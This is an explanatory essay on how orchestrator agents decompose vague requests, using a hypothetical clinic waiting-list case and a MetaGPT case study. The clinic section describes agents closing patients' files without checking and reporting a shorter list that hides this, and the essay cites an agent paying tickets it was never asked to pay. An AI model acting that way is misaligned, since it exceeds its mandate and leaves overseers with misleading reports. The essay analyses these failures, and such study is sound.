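# How Orchestrator and Planner Agents Interpret Ambiguous Goals

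## How an orchestrator turns a request into subtasks

Many AI systems now use several language-model agents to handle one request. One agent, the orchestrator, interprets a person's request, splits the work into subtasks and assigns them to other agents, the workers. Engineers call the splitting decomposition. Decomposing a precise request is mostly a matter of organisation. If the request is vague, the orchestrator must first decide what it means, and the workers then act on that interpretation, often without seeing the person's own words.

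Several commercial products work this way. *E3-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training orchestrators, lists among them the agent teams in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and the Agent Swarm in Kimi K2.5.

### Agents, context and harnesses

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. The text it can draw on for its next output is its context, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far, and the contents of any file it has opened. Context has a limited size, and a fact about the task that lies outside it cannot influence the output. An agent runs a model in a loop. The model receives a prompt and proposes an action, such as a web search or an edit to a file. Ordinary software performs the action, the result joins the context, and the model proposes the next step. Anthropic's engineering account *How we built our multi-agent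 research system* (2025) describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

The software that assembles the context and runs the tools is the harness. In Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, a coding agent, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) acknowledges. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) proposes four conditions: a loop, a tool interface, active management of the context, and at least one control that works regardless of what the model does, such as a cap on tool calls. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a longer list of what a harness determines. The first item, "what the model sees", matters most for orchestration because the harness determines whether a worker's context contains the person's original message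 or only the orchestrator's account of it.

The word "orchestrator" also has more than one meaning. De Macedo uses it only for software that runs fixed steps in a fixed order, whatever the results along the way. Liu and colleagues, like most people who write about multi-agent systems, use it for an agent that plans the work and directs the other agents.

### Why builders split the work

A harness often needs only one agent. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, recommends starting with a single agent. Anthropic's engineers had watched teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs and then find that better prompting of one agent worked equally well.

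Using several agents can help when a single context fills up with clutter. Suppose a customer-support agent has to diagnose a technical fault and also look up the customer's orders. The lookup can add 2,000 or more tokens (the word fragments that models process) to the context the agent needs for the diagnosis. A separate worker can search the order history and return only the 50 to 100 relevant tokens. Builders also split work so that agents can search in parallel, or so that each agent has a small set of tools, since an agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to pick the right one.

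Dividing a request among workers can improve performance substantially. In Anthropic's 2025 account, an orchestrator running Claude Opus 4 with workers running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on research tasks. One task was to identify every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The orchestrator divided the companies among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed. The 90.2% figure deserves some caution because Anthropic ran the test internally, on models that are now more than a year old, and its engineers think multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. These systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. According to Anthropic's 2026 guidance, they use three to ten times as many as a single agent on an equivalent task.

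Separate contexts have another drawback, which is harder to measure. Isolating a worker keeps clutter out of its context, but it can also keep out the reason for the task. According to the same guidance, context can be lost at each handoff, when a task or result passes from one agent to another.

### From request to final answer

In Anthropic's research system, the orchestrator is a lead agent. It analyses a person's query, develops a strategy and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens and the plan might otherwise be lost. It then creates workers, which Anthropic calls subagents, and gives each a research task. The subagents search independently and return their findings. The lead agent combines these and, if it decides it needs more research, creates more subagents or changes its strategy. When it has enough, another agent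 adds citations and the system returns a report to the person.

Liu and colleagues represent a plan as a graph. Each node pairs a subtask with the agent responsible for it, and an arrow from one node to another means the second subtask needs the first one's output. A subtask can start once everything it depends on has finished, so independent subtasks run at the same time.

Designers disagree about how much of the decomposition to fix at the start. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), the planner decomposes the task before considering which workers are available, and the decomposition stays fixed while the system assigns the subtasks. Liu and colleagues object that early results often change where one subtask ends and the next begins. Their orchestrator therefore plans one intermediate objective at a time and looks at the results before proposing another.

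Replanning gives an orchestrator a chance to revise its reading of the request, but probably a weaker one than it seems, because the results come from subtasks the orchestrator defined. It is easy to tell from the results that a search found nothing or a file would not open. But if the orchestrator misread the request and the workers did exactly as instructed, the results may look good.

After making a plan, the orchestrator gives each worker a brief, a text describing what to do. Anthropic's engineers concluded from failures that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of their lead agent sent out instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The delegation rules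 in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of handoff, also require every brief to be "self-contained".

That is good advice for getting work done, but it also means a worker whose brief leaves nothing open has no reason to ask what the person wanted.

The orchestrator may also have no easy way to ask the user what they meant. In Andreux, Bakler and colleagues' *Surfer 2* (2025), which operates computers through their screens, the orchestrator has four actions: create a plan, delegate, replan and answer. The orchestrators in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) can dispatch workers, wait for progress or finish. Neither system has a dedicated action for asking the user a question before work begins. Unless such an orchestrator uses its final answer to ask, it has to choose one interpretation of a vague request and proceed.

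### What a request can leave unclear

A request is underspecified when it and its context leave open which of several outcomes the person wants. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes three things that may be unclear. The goal is the final state or product the person wants. The context, used here more narrowly than the model's context above, is the information needed to produce it: which records, sources, and people. The constraints are the limits on how to get there, such as permitted actions, approvals, and things that must not change.

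Any of the three can be ambiguous, meaning its wording has more than one reasonable reading, or missing, meaning needed information is absent. The examples below simplify tasks from the same benchmark.

| What is unclear | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Give me a suitable summary of this file", from a person who wants a count of its lines | "The file is in the input folder", with nothing about what to produce |
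| Context | "Use the available sources for the sales report", where several sets of figures exist | "Write the sales report", with no source and no instructions for submitting it |
| Constraint | "Don't open anything clearly secret", where a private profile looks like part of the job | "Find three meeting slots", from a person who forgot to rule out private profiles |

Unlike the gaps in the other cells, the missing constraint in the last cell leaves a request that looks complete, so the agent can finish the job without any sign that something was left out. An agent that receives no goal can at least notice that it has nothing to do.

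### A clinic's waiting list

In a hypothetical case, a clinic manager tells an orchestrator, "Cut our waiting list by summer." The list holds 100 patients. Eighty are routine and need one hour of clinic time each. The other 20 are complex, need four hours each, and have waited over 30 weeks, longer than any routine patient. Treating everyone would take 160 hours, but the clinic has only 40 extra hours before summer. Its ordinary sessions just keep pace with new referrals, so they don't change the length of the list.

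The orchestrator could read the message in at least three ways. Under reading A, the goal is to have as few people waiting as possible, so the extra hours go to the patients who need the least time. Under reading B, they go first to the patients who have waited longest. Under reading C, the orchestrator closes the files of the 25 patients who never answered a letter asking whether they still wanted to be seen.

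| Reading | What happens | Patients treated from the extra hours | Patients left on the list | Of the 20 very long waits, how many remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 routine patients get appointments | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 10 complex patients get appointments | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| C | 25 files close | 0 | 75 | Depends on whose files they are |

The clinic can combine A and B, but the tension remains. If it treats *c* complex patients and spends the remaining hours on routine ones, it treats 40 − 3*c* people in total. The list ends at 60 + 3*c*, and 20 − *c* very long waits remain. Each long wait the clinic ends leaves the list three names longer than if it had spent those hours on routine patients.

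In the terms of the previous table, A and B differ because of an ambiguous goal, since "cut" could apply to the number of names or the length of the waits. C is possible because of a missing constraint, since the manager did not say whether the clinic may take people off the list without seeing them. "Summer" is also vague, so the orchestrator will have to turn it into a date.

Now suppose that the orchestrator has chosen and writes a brief. Under reading A, a worker with access to the booking system might receive this:

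> From the attached list, select 40 patients who need a one-hour appointment, earliest referral first. Book each of them into an extra clinic session before 1 June. Use only the booking system and leave existing appointments as they are. Return a table of patient number, date and time.

Under reading B the same worker might receive:

> From the attached list, select the 10 patients who have waited longest. Book each of them into a four-hour block in the extra clinic sessions before 1 June. Use only the booking system and leave existing appointments as they are. Return a table of patient number, date and time.

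And under reading C, a worker with access to patient records:

> Compare the attached list with the replies to the March contact letter. Close the file of every patient who did not reply, enter "no response" as the reason, and send the standard notice. Use only the records system and do not alter the file of anyone who replied. Return the number of files closed and the new list total.

All three briefs have an objective, an output format, a named tool and a boundary, and none would seem vague or dangerous to the worker. The first looks like ordinary scheduling and gives the worker no reason to consider the 20 complex patients who will keep waiting. The third looks like routine administration. Some of those 25 people may have recovered, and others may have moved house or been unable to read the letter, but the brief doesn't tell the worker to check.

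Each worker could follow its brief without error and report success. The orchestrator could then truthfully tell the manager that the waiting list is down from 100 to 60, or to 90, or to 75. A manager who saw only those totals would probably like B least, and could not tell that under C the clinic had treated nobody from the list. Checking the worker's output against its brief would not help, because the output matches the brief. Comparing the brief with the manager's message would help, but the worker may never have received that message.

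Does the manager who wrote the six-word message make this choice, or does the model that read it, or the people who built the system? At what point between the message and the closed file could a person catch it?

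## Why splitting up a vague goal involves choices of value

In the clinic example, the orchestrator could not learn from the booking system whether the manager cared more about the number of people waiting or about the people who had waited longest. It still had to decide which mattered more before it could assign the 40 extra hours. Theorists of organisations, planning and delegation have described versions of this problem, many long before language models existed.

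### Facts, values and subgoals

Herbert Simon thought that the way to understand an organisation was to study how its members make decisions. In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, he complains that writers on administration focus on getting things done and neglect the choice of what to do (Simon, 1997).

Simon divided the premises of a decision into two kinds. According to Simonsen's (1994) lecture note *Herbert A. Simon*, factual premises concern how things are, while value premises concern how things ought to be and include goals as well as moral and legal limits. The difference doesn't depend on certainty. A rough guess about next month's referrals is still a factual premise, and "don't turn away sick people" is a value premise even if everyone is sure of it.

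Simon gave the example of a park foreman who can have his crew cut grass, plant, mend roads or clear litter. The foreman's facts are budgets, working methods and unit costs. His values are the standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation that law and society have set. He can't work out from better cost information whether a tidy lawn matters more than a smooth road. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) opens with a passage that says, more generally, that reasoning can begin only once there are values to achieve as well as facts about the world.

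Choosing between readings A and B requires a value judgment that even perfect data on the clinic's patients could not supply. As worked out earlier, each long wait the clinic ends means three fewer names taken off the list. Suppose the manager thinks ending one long wait is worth taking *w* names off the list. If the clinic treats *c* complex patients, the part of the outcome that depends on *c* is worth (*w* − 3)*c* to the manager. When *w* is above 3, all 40 hours should go to complex patients, as in reading B. When it is below 3, none should, as in reading A. An orchestrator that picks A therefore acts as if *w* were below 3, whether or not it reasoned about *w*.

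An instruction to be efficient wouldn't help to choose between readings A and B. Under Simon's criterion of efficiency, when options require equal resources, one chooses the option that attains more of the organisation's objectives. Both readings take 40 hours, and which attains more depends on *w*. Simon acknowledged that the criterion "neither solves nor avoids this problem of comparability".

Goals also form a hierarchy. People often want one thing for the sake of another, so a goal at one level is a means to the goals above it and an end for the levels below. The clinic manager wants 40 booked appointments as a means to a shorter list, but for the worker that receives the brief, those bookings are the end. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, an online summary of Simon's theory, concludes that evidence can show whether a means works, but an end is valid only by consensus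 or on someone's say-so. The worker can check that it has booked 40 people, but it can't judge whether booking them was right without the goal one level up, which it may not have been told.

Under Simon's definition of authority, a subordinate lets a superior's decision serve as a premise of his own choices "without deliberation on his own part on the expedience of those premises". An orchestrator's brief works in much the same way. It presents the orchestrator's answer to a question of value as a fixed part of the worker's task, alongside factual details such as the name of the spreadsheet.

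Decisions low in the hierarchy can involve values too, because a means usually has effects beyond the end it serves. Closing 25 files shortens the list, but it also changes what happens to 25 people, and someone has to judge whether that is acceptable. The TheorizeIt summary leans toward putting values at the top, with "what" decisions, and facts at the bottom, with "how" decisions, although it treats the mix of fact and value as a matter of degree. Simon himself doubted that chains of means and ends could separate the two.

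Simon preferred to describe a decision as listing the possible strategies, working out the consequences of each, and comparing the results. He also knew that people rarely do this. They think of a few options and stop at one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. An orchestrator that adopts the first workable plan is satisficing too. It never compares one reading of the goal with another, so the choice between them isn't exposed.

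### One task, several methods

Computer scientists faced the same issue when they tried to automate planning. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, a program breaks a high-level task into smaller tasks and keeps breaking those down until only actions it can execute directly remain. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces its language for AI plans to this tradition.

Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau gave the approach a formal basis in *HTN Planning: Complexity and Expressivity* (1994). Their planner has a library of methods, each a pair (α, *d*), where α is a task and *d* is a network of smaller tasks with constraints on their order and on the conditions that must hold. Accomplishing everything in *d* is one way to accomplish α. The library may contain several methods for the same α, so the planner can try another if one fails.

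They also separated goal tasks from compound tasks. A goal task names a condition to make true, such as having a house. A compound task, such as building a house, calls for a set of activities. Some compound tasks are hard to express as goals. Someone who makes a round trip to New York ends up where they began, so the final state looks the same as if they had stayed home. For such a task, the methods in the library determine what counts as completing it.

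"Cut the waiting list" behaves like a compound task whose methods disagree. A library for the clinic might contain these three:

- (cut the list, book 40 routine patients)
- (cut the list, book the 10 patients who have waited longest)
- (cut the list, close the files of people who did not reply)

All three methods are executable, so under the formalism all three accomplish the task, and the planner needs some other rule to choose between them. A planner that tries methods in library order will take the first. A planner that minimises clinic hours will close the files, since that uses none. Either rule determines who gets treated, although neither takes patients into account. Because these methods lead to different end states, choosing between them also means choosing a goal.

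Many choices of method don't involve values. If a worker can read the list from either a spreadsheet or a database and the same patients get the same appointments, the choice is a matter of convenience. To tell whether a choice involves values, we can check whether the methods lead to outcomes that the manager or the patients would rank differently.

In classical HTN planning, a person writes the method library before the program runs, so anyone can read the available methods to see how the planner would interpret "cut the list". An LLM orchestrator typically composes its method after the request arrives. This lets it handle requests nobody foresaw, but it means there is no library to inspect beforehand.

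### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

Once the orchestrator has chosen, it passes on a conclusion. *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published in 1958) calls this "uncertainty absorption", which happens when someone draws inferences from a body of evidence and communicates the inferences in place of the evidence. Suppose a clerk reads a hundred customer letters and reports that customers dislike the new packaging. The manager can't tell whether 90 letters contained that complaint or 55, or whether the clerk also counted complaints about the price. He can check the report for consistency and compare it with other reports, but mostly he has to trust the clerk.

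March and Simon argued that people who must rely on a summary are open to influence from whoever wrote it, so where an organisation absorbs uncertainty affects who has influence in it. The clerk may gain a say over packaging without having any formal authority over it.

Their account mainly concerns facts, but an interpretation of a vague request can be passed on in the same way. Suppose the orchestrator considered all three readings, found A slightly more likely, and wrote the brief for A. The worker receives an instruction to book 40 routine patients, while the other readings and the orchestrator's uncertainty stay in the orchestrator's context. The brief can look exactly like one written after the manager had explicitly asked for the fewest possible names.

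Organisations absorb uncertainty because nobody could work if every message came with its full evidence. Some designers have gone further and kept subordinates ignorant on principle. The clearest example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, arranged learning programs in a hierarchy of managers and sub-managers that learned to find a goal in a maze. Higher-level managers handled larger regions of the maze.

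Under reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for doing what the manager asked, such as reaching an assigned region, even if this doesn't help with the manager's own task. A sub-manager that disobeys gets no reward, even if it happens to bring the whole system closer to the goal.

Under information hiding, each level sees only what it needs. A sub-manager does not know what task its manager received, and a manager does not know how those further down carried out a command. Each manager does need to know whether the tasks it set were completed and at what cost.

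Both rules are useful because managers issue poor commands early in training. If sub-managers were also penalized for these commands, they would receive confusing signals and learn slowly. With reward hiding, they can become good at moving around the maze before the system first reaches the goal.

An orchestrator's worker judged only against its brief is much like Dayan and Hinton's sub-manager, and the clinic's third worker would earn full marks for closing 25 files. But in the feudal system, the top level receives a true signal from the environment, because the program either finds the goal in the maze or doesn't. Over many trials, managers that issue bad commands go unrewarded and improve. An orchestrator handling one vague request usually has no such signal while it works. The clinic manager's reaction comes later, if at all, and may rest on a total that doesn't show what happened. Having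 workers follow commands without knowing the larger goal is therefore safer when the top level can find out that it was wrong.

Guan and colleagues hide information for a different purpose. They designed NormCode for fields such as law and medicine, where an auditor may need to know exactly what information each step of a workflow received. Each step in a NormCode plan can use only the inputs explicitly passed to it. If one step summarises a document and the next receives only the summary, that next step cannot access the original. This keeps stray material from earlier steps out of later ones and lets an auditor reconstruct every input.

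This helps the auditor, who can compare the summary with the document, but the step that received only the summary can't make that comparison. NormCode leaves the choice of each step's inputs to the plan's author, who could include the person's original request in every step. Isolation becomes a problem for interpretation when the author leaves that request out.

### Filling gaps in an instruction

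Economists and lawyers call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what the parties should do in every situation that might arise. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, and writing down even what they do foresee takes a lot of work. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argued that the objective a designer gives an AI system is incomplete in the same way.

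Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared a robot with a human employee, each assigned to carry boxes across a room with a vase in the path. The employee's contract doesn't mention the vase, but the employee walks around it because custom, law and common sense about what an employer would mind fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no such guidance and may knock the vase over. They concluded that writing better objectives would never be enough, and that AI systems would also need some way to draw on the norms that complete human contracts.

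Their argument predates today's language models, which have learned a great deal about human custom from text. A current model told to close the files of people who didn't reply might well pause before closing the file of a patient who was in hospital when the letter went out. But it could do so only if the brief or the tools had put the hospital stay in its context.

Using an orchestrator involves at least two incomplete instructions, the manager's request and the orchestrator's brief. The gaps in the brief are harder to notice because the brief looks finished.

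Some researchers treat the ability to work from incomplete instructions as part of what makes a system an agent. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists underspecification, the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how, as one of four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency. The others are directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) uses four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A system that can break a complicated goal into subgoals and pursue them ranks higher on goal complexity than one that performs a single fixed task.

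Both accounts imply that people want an orchestrator that can break down a goal without having every step spelled out. But underspecification in Chan and colleagues' sense leaves open how to reach a goal, while the clinic manager's message leaves open which goal to reach. Simon's doubt about separating means from ends applies here. Closing files looks like a means, but a system built to be good at finding means may also decide what the goal is when it chooses one.

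*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when it leaves either question open, and points out that the same words can be clear in one setting and underspecified in another. When an agent commits to one reading of an underspecified request and acts without asking, the paper calls the result interpretation-level misalignment. In its example, a user asks an agent to "handle" a request and the agent pays overdue tickets, though it could equally have rejected the request, notified the user or asked for confirmation. Because the payment is consistent with the instruction, the paper treats this as a separate category from picking the wrong tool or entering the wrong amount.

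*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) places the problem within a general theory of delegation. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the mandate is the authorisation the principal gives. Agency loss occurs when the agent departs from what the principal authorised or expected. This differs from ordinary failure, such as when an agent can't open a file but remains within its mandate. Agency loss comes from the conditions of delegation, for example when an agent misreads its mandate or when nobody can observe what it does.

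Ferreira represents delegation as a loop in which loss can occur at each of five points. First, the agent translates the mandate into its own intentions, policies and priorities. It then chooses its behaviour and perhaps delegates further. The translation can go wrong even if the agent has no interests of its own. The agent may use a poor proxy for the goal, rely on stale memory, or apply a general assumption where this particular person wanted something else. Ferreira proposes governing the translation as well as the behaviour that follows, and keeping the mandate distinguishable from the agent's learned habits.

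Each further delegation adds risk, since an agent may compress context or misinterpret permissions as it passes work on. Ferreira also notes that the party who assigns a subtask may not be the ultimate principal. The worker in the clinic takes instructions from the orchestrator but works for the manager, so it may follow its instructions and still fail the manager.

Ferreira's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Because the translation comes first in the loop, later stages can work perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing. Its position doesn't show that it causes the most losses, or the worst.

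### How much of the wish can reach a worker

Information theory makes this more exact. Let *U* be what the person wants, *G* the request, *P* the orchestrator's plan and *b* the brief that a worker receives. Before the request arrives, *U* could be any of several things, each with some probability. The mutual information between *U* and *G*, written I(*U*;*G*), is how much reading the request reduces uncertainty about *U* on average. It is measured in bits, and one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. If reading the request doesn't change the probabilities, the mutual information is zero.

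Now suppose that what the person wants can influence the plan only through the request, and the brief only through the plan. Then

I(*U*;*b*) ≤ I(*U*;*P*) ≤ I(*U*;*G*).

This is a standard result called the data-processing inequality. The orchestrator made the plan from the request, so someone who already has the request learns nothing more about *U* from the plan. The request and plan together therefore carry exactly I(*U*;*G*). They must also carry at least as much information about *U* as the plan alone, so I(*U*;*P*) cannot exceed I(*U*;*G*). By the same argument, the brief cannot carry more information about *U* than the plan does.

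In the clinic example, leave reading C aside and suppose, with made-up probabilities, that half of all managers in this position want A and half want B, which gives one bit of uncertainty. Managers who want A always write "cut our waiting list". Of those who want B, half write "cut our waiting times" and half write "cut our waiting list". Three quarters of all messages then contain "list". After such a message, the odds are two to one in favour of A, which leaves about 0.92 bits of uncertainty. A message containing "times" leaves none. On average, the request conveys 1 − 0.75 × 0.92, or about 0.31 bits.

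| What the worker sees | Information about A or B | Best possible rate of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| A brief from an orchestrator that plans for A whatever the wording | 0 bits | 50% |
| The same brief with the manager's message attached | 0.31 bits | 75% |
| A brief from an orchestrator that plans for A after "list" and B after "times" | 0.31 bits | 75% |
| Any of these, plus a truthful answer from the manager | 1 bit | 100% |

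The brief in the top row can give a date, a number of patients and a format for the results and still contain nothing about what this manager wanted, because the orchestrator would have written the same brief for any manager. Detail makes a brief easier to follow, but not better evidence of what the person wanted.

A worker that receives the manager's original message along with the orchestrator's instructions can recover what the careless orchestrator left out. It will still be wrong a quarter of the time, because the manager never put some of the needed information in the message.

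The bottom row exceeds I(*U*;*G*) without contradicting the inequality, because the answer reaches the worker by a route outside the chain. Other evidence about the manager's wishes can also reach the worker this way. The worker might find minutes of a meeting at which the manager promised to end the 30-week waits. Even the waiting list could help, if managers with many very long waits tend to care about them. The orchestrator can also get evidence from outside the chain, by reading files or remembering earlier conversations, and its plan may then contain more information about *U* than the request did. But a model's general knowledge of clinics affects only the odds it starts from, and can't distinguish this manager from others in the same position.

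None of this measures how much information a real system loses. The inequality only sets an upper bound, and it counts every bit equally, regardless of importance. A brief could preserve much about the manager's preferred date and table format while losing the one bit that determines which patients get treated.

### Who else interprets the request

Simon would probably have objected to the idea that only the orchestrator interprets the goal. He opens *Administrative Behavior* by rejecting the view that decision-making ends once the top of an organisation has set its general purpose. He wrote that deciding "pervades the entire administrative organization". In an organisation of any size, supervisors in the middle elaborate and modify what they receive before it reaches the people who do the work.

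Workers do interpret their briefs. Under the clinic's third brief, a worker must close the file of every patient who "did not reply", and so has to decide whether a voicemail or a letter from the patient's daughter counts as a reply. If the brief had read only "deal with the people who never answered", the worker would also have had to choose between closing their files, writing again and telephoning them, much like the agent that had to "handle" a request. The usual advice to make briefs precise and self-contained moves this interpretation from the worker to the orchestrator.

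Designers also interpret goals before any user makes a request. If they give the orchestrator a standing instruction to prefer plans that help the most people per hour, they have settled the conflict between A and B in favour of A for every clinic that uses the product. They determine whether the orchestrator has an action for asking the user questions, which the two systems described earlier lacked, and what it remembers about a person. They also influence what Ferreira calls the generic profile, an agent's broad assumptions about what usually matters. *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019), a commentary on Simon's work, presents him as most interested in the specific arrangements that bring factual and value claims into a decision. In an agent system, designers make many of those arrangements, so the orchestrator sometimes only applies a choice they made months earlier.

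Replanning raises a further difficulty for the claim, because an orchestrator can revise its interpretation of the goal. If a worker reported that 20 patients had waited more than 30 weeks, the orchestrator could reasonably reconsider whether the manager wanted the shortest list. But the brief for reading A covers only patient numbers, dates and times, so the worker is unlikely to report those waits.

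These objections defeat the strong claim that the orchestrator alone decides what a request means, but a narrower claim about the orchestrator's influence holds up better. Simon observes that a major doesn't fight the battle himself but probably influences its outcome more than any single machine gunner, because he determines each gunner's position and objective. An orchestrator is in a similar position. Under reading A, a worker can decide how to treat an incomplete record or a calendar clash, but it can't give the hours to complex patients without disobeying its brief.

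If workers receive only their briefs, the orchestrator is also the last agent that can compare the person's words with the plan. A check on the worker won't easily replace that comparison. She and colleagues designed a guard that tests whether an agent's proposed action is the only one that the user's request and the rest of the context support. Closing 25 files should fail this test if the guard is given the manager's message, but pass if it is given the brief for reading C instead, because the brief has only one reading.

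The narrower claim is therefore strongest when designers have left the question open and workers see only their briefs. If a standing instruction has already settled the question, the orchestrator carries out the designers' choice. Workers who can read the original request, consult other evidence or ask the person questions have some chance of noticing that the orchestrator chose badly.

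## MetaGPT: the interpretation written into a requirements document

MetaGPT is an open-source framework, released in 2023, that organizes language-model agents like the staff of a small software company. A person types a request such as "Create a snake game", and the agents write the program. One agent, the Product Manager, first interprets the request and writes its interpretation in a document that the other agents can read. Because they can read this document, MetaGPT's workers have a better chance of noticing a misreading than the worker in the clinic example, which had only a brief.

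As first published, MetaGPT (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) divides the orchestrator's job among several agents. Its workflow is modelled on the standard operating procedures of human software firms, with the order of work fixed in advance. The Product Manager interprets the request, and the Architect and Project Manager do most of the work of breaking it down.

### From one line to a program

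The Product Manager writes a product requirements document, which software firms use to set out what a product should do before anyone designs it. The document contains goals, user stories (short statements of what a user wants to do and why), an analysis of competing products, and a requirement pool, a list of features ranked by priority. Hong and colleagues call the document a preliminary functional breakdown, so the Product Manager interprets the request and begins to decompose it in the same document.

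| Agent | Works mainly from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Product Manager | The person's request | Requirements document |
| Architect | Requirements document | List of files, data structures, interfaces, and a diagram of how the parts call each other |
| Project Manager | The Architect's design | Task list, with a separate task for each code file |
| Engineer | Its task, the design and the requirements document | Code |
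| QA (quality assurance) Engineer | The code | Tests and bug fixes |

MetaGPT's agents exchange documents and diagrams instead of chatting. Hong and colleagues compare free conversation between agents to the game of telephone, in which a message gets distorted as it passes from player to player. They gave each role a fixed output format to prevent this distortion.

The Engineer also runs its code. If an error appears, the Engineer checks the code against the requirements document and the design, revises it, and tries again, up to three times. This process can catch code that departs from the requirements document, but not a misreading of the user's request in the document itself.

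### What each agent can read

Every agent publishes its output to a shared message pool, so any agent can retrieve information without asking another. Because reading every message would overload the agents, each role subscribes to the kinds relevant to its work. The Architect, for example, follows the requirements document and has little use for the QA Engineer's output. Each agent starts only when it has all the documents it depends on.

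Two posts on a Chinese technical site, *2.metagpt中的软件公司智能体 (ProductManager 角色)* and *3.metagpt中的软件公司智能体 (Architect 角色)*, reproduce the code for the Product Manager and the Architect, with logs from December 2024. In the logs, a person asks in Chinese for a snake game. The Product Manager copies the request word for word into a field called "Original Requirements", and the software then puts the entire requirements document into the Architect's prompt, so the Architect sees both the person's words and the Product Manager's interpretation of them. In the earlier calculation, this arrangement let a worker recover what a careless orchestrator had left out.

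MetaGPT's workers can therefore see the interpretation, but not how the Product Manager arrived at it. The document in the log has twelve fields, and none of them is for the readings that the Product Manager rejected or for its reasons. The Architect could compare a goal in the document with the request and might notice a second reading, but it couldn't tell whether the Product Manager had considered that reading.

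*What is MetaGPT?* (Winland and Syed, 2024), an IBM explainer, gives the example of a request for a web application that lets wealth managers in America, the United Kingdom and Spain review clients' portfolios and recommend "appropriate" funds. A fund might be appropriate because it suits the client's tolerance for risk, because its fees are low, or because local rules allow the manager to sell it. One user story in the requirements document bases the recommendations on the client's investment goals and risk tolerance. That is a sensible reading, but the document never mentions fees.

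More surprisingly, the requirement pool in the same example puts the recommendation engine last, in the lowest of three priority classes, although recommending funds was half of what the person asked for. Security, support for English and Spanish, and live financial data get top priority. The Architect can read this ranking but has no explanation for it, and an Engineer short of time would presumably drop the recommendations first. The document's last field, "Anything UNCLEAR", reads "There are no unclear points."

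Hong and colleagues write that one of the challenges MetaGPT alleviates or solves is expanding short descriptions accurately to eliminate ambiguity. MetaGPT does eliminate ambiguity for later agents, which receive a single interpretation, but that interpretation may be wrong.

### The drawing app and the colour meter

An appendix to the MetaGPT paper follows a project from start to finish, and the agents seem at first to lose track of the request. The person asks them to "write a python3 GUI app such that you can draw an image with it". The requirements document instead describes a colour meter, a tool that displays the red, green and blue values of the point under the cursor. Even the field for the original request describes the colour meter. The Architect then designs a package named "color_meter" and writes "The requirement is clear to me." in the "Anything UNCLEAR" field. The finished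 program is called "Drawing App".

The appendix probably splices together two runs, so this is not good evidence that agents drift away from requests. The later agents deliver a drawing app, which would be odd if the Product Manager had replaced it with a colour meter. The captions of the charts and diagrams in between also refer to a drawing app. The code sample fits the design badly, since the design captures pixels from the screen, while the code opens a dialog where the user picks a colour, as someone might before drawing a line.

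The appendix is more useful for showing what the process checks. The QA Engineer's tests check that the selected colour starts as black and that the program returns white after the test sets the colour to white. Both tests could pass in either program. Nothing in the demonstration compares the requirements document with the original request. Winland and Syed quote a prompt for reviewing whether the Architect's design meets the requirements document and follows good practice. An agent following that prompt can see the original request, which is included in the document, but is not instructed to check the document against it.

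The snake-game logs record a small departure from the request in a real run. The Product Manager has standing instructions to use the user's language. The user wrote in Chinese, but the Product Manager wrote its requirements document in English, with the Chinese request copied into the middle. The Architect, which was also instructed to match the human's language, continued in English. This is one run on one model, GLM-4-flash, and the mistake is harmless. But it was easy to spot, and the Architect didn't correct it even with the request in context.

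### What happens to an unclear point

In the 2024 code, the Architect's instruction for "Anything UNCLEAR" is "Mention unclear project aspects, then try to clarify it." This tells the model to answer its own questions. It can't ask the user, because the Architect's only action is to write a design.

In the snake-game run, the Product Manager wrote in the field that it was unclear whether the person had design preferences or branding requirements. The Architect received that note and raised a different question, whether the game should run on its own or in a web browser. That question was reasonable because the answer affects which files the program needs. The software saved the design anyway, about 13 seconds after the Architect started.

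The Architect left its own question open but wrote the design as if it had been answered. The design describes a web server as something to add "if we want to deploy it online", but it also includes a file for the server, and its call sequence starts the server every time the game runs. An Engineer following the design would build a web component that the person may not want.

The code for the Architect's design step retrieves two fields of the finished design by name, the data structures and the call sequence, and saves them as diagrams. It doesn't do this for "Anything UNCLEAR", so a question in that field doesn't pause the run or alert anyone. The text stays in the saved design, where a later agent or a person who opens the file might read it.

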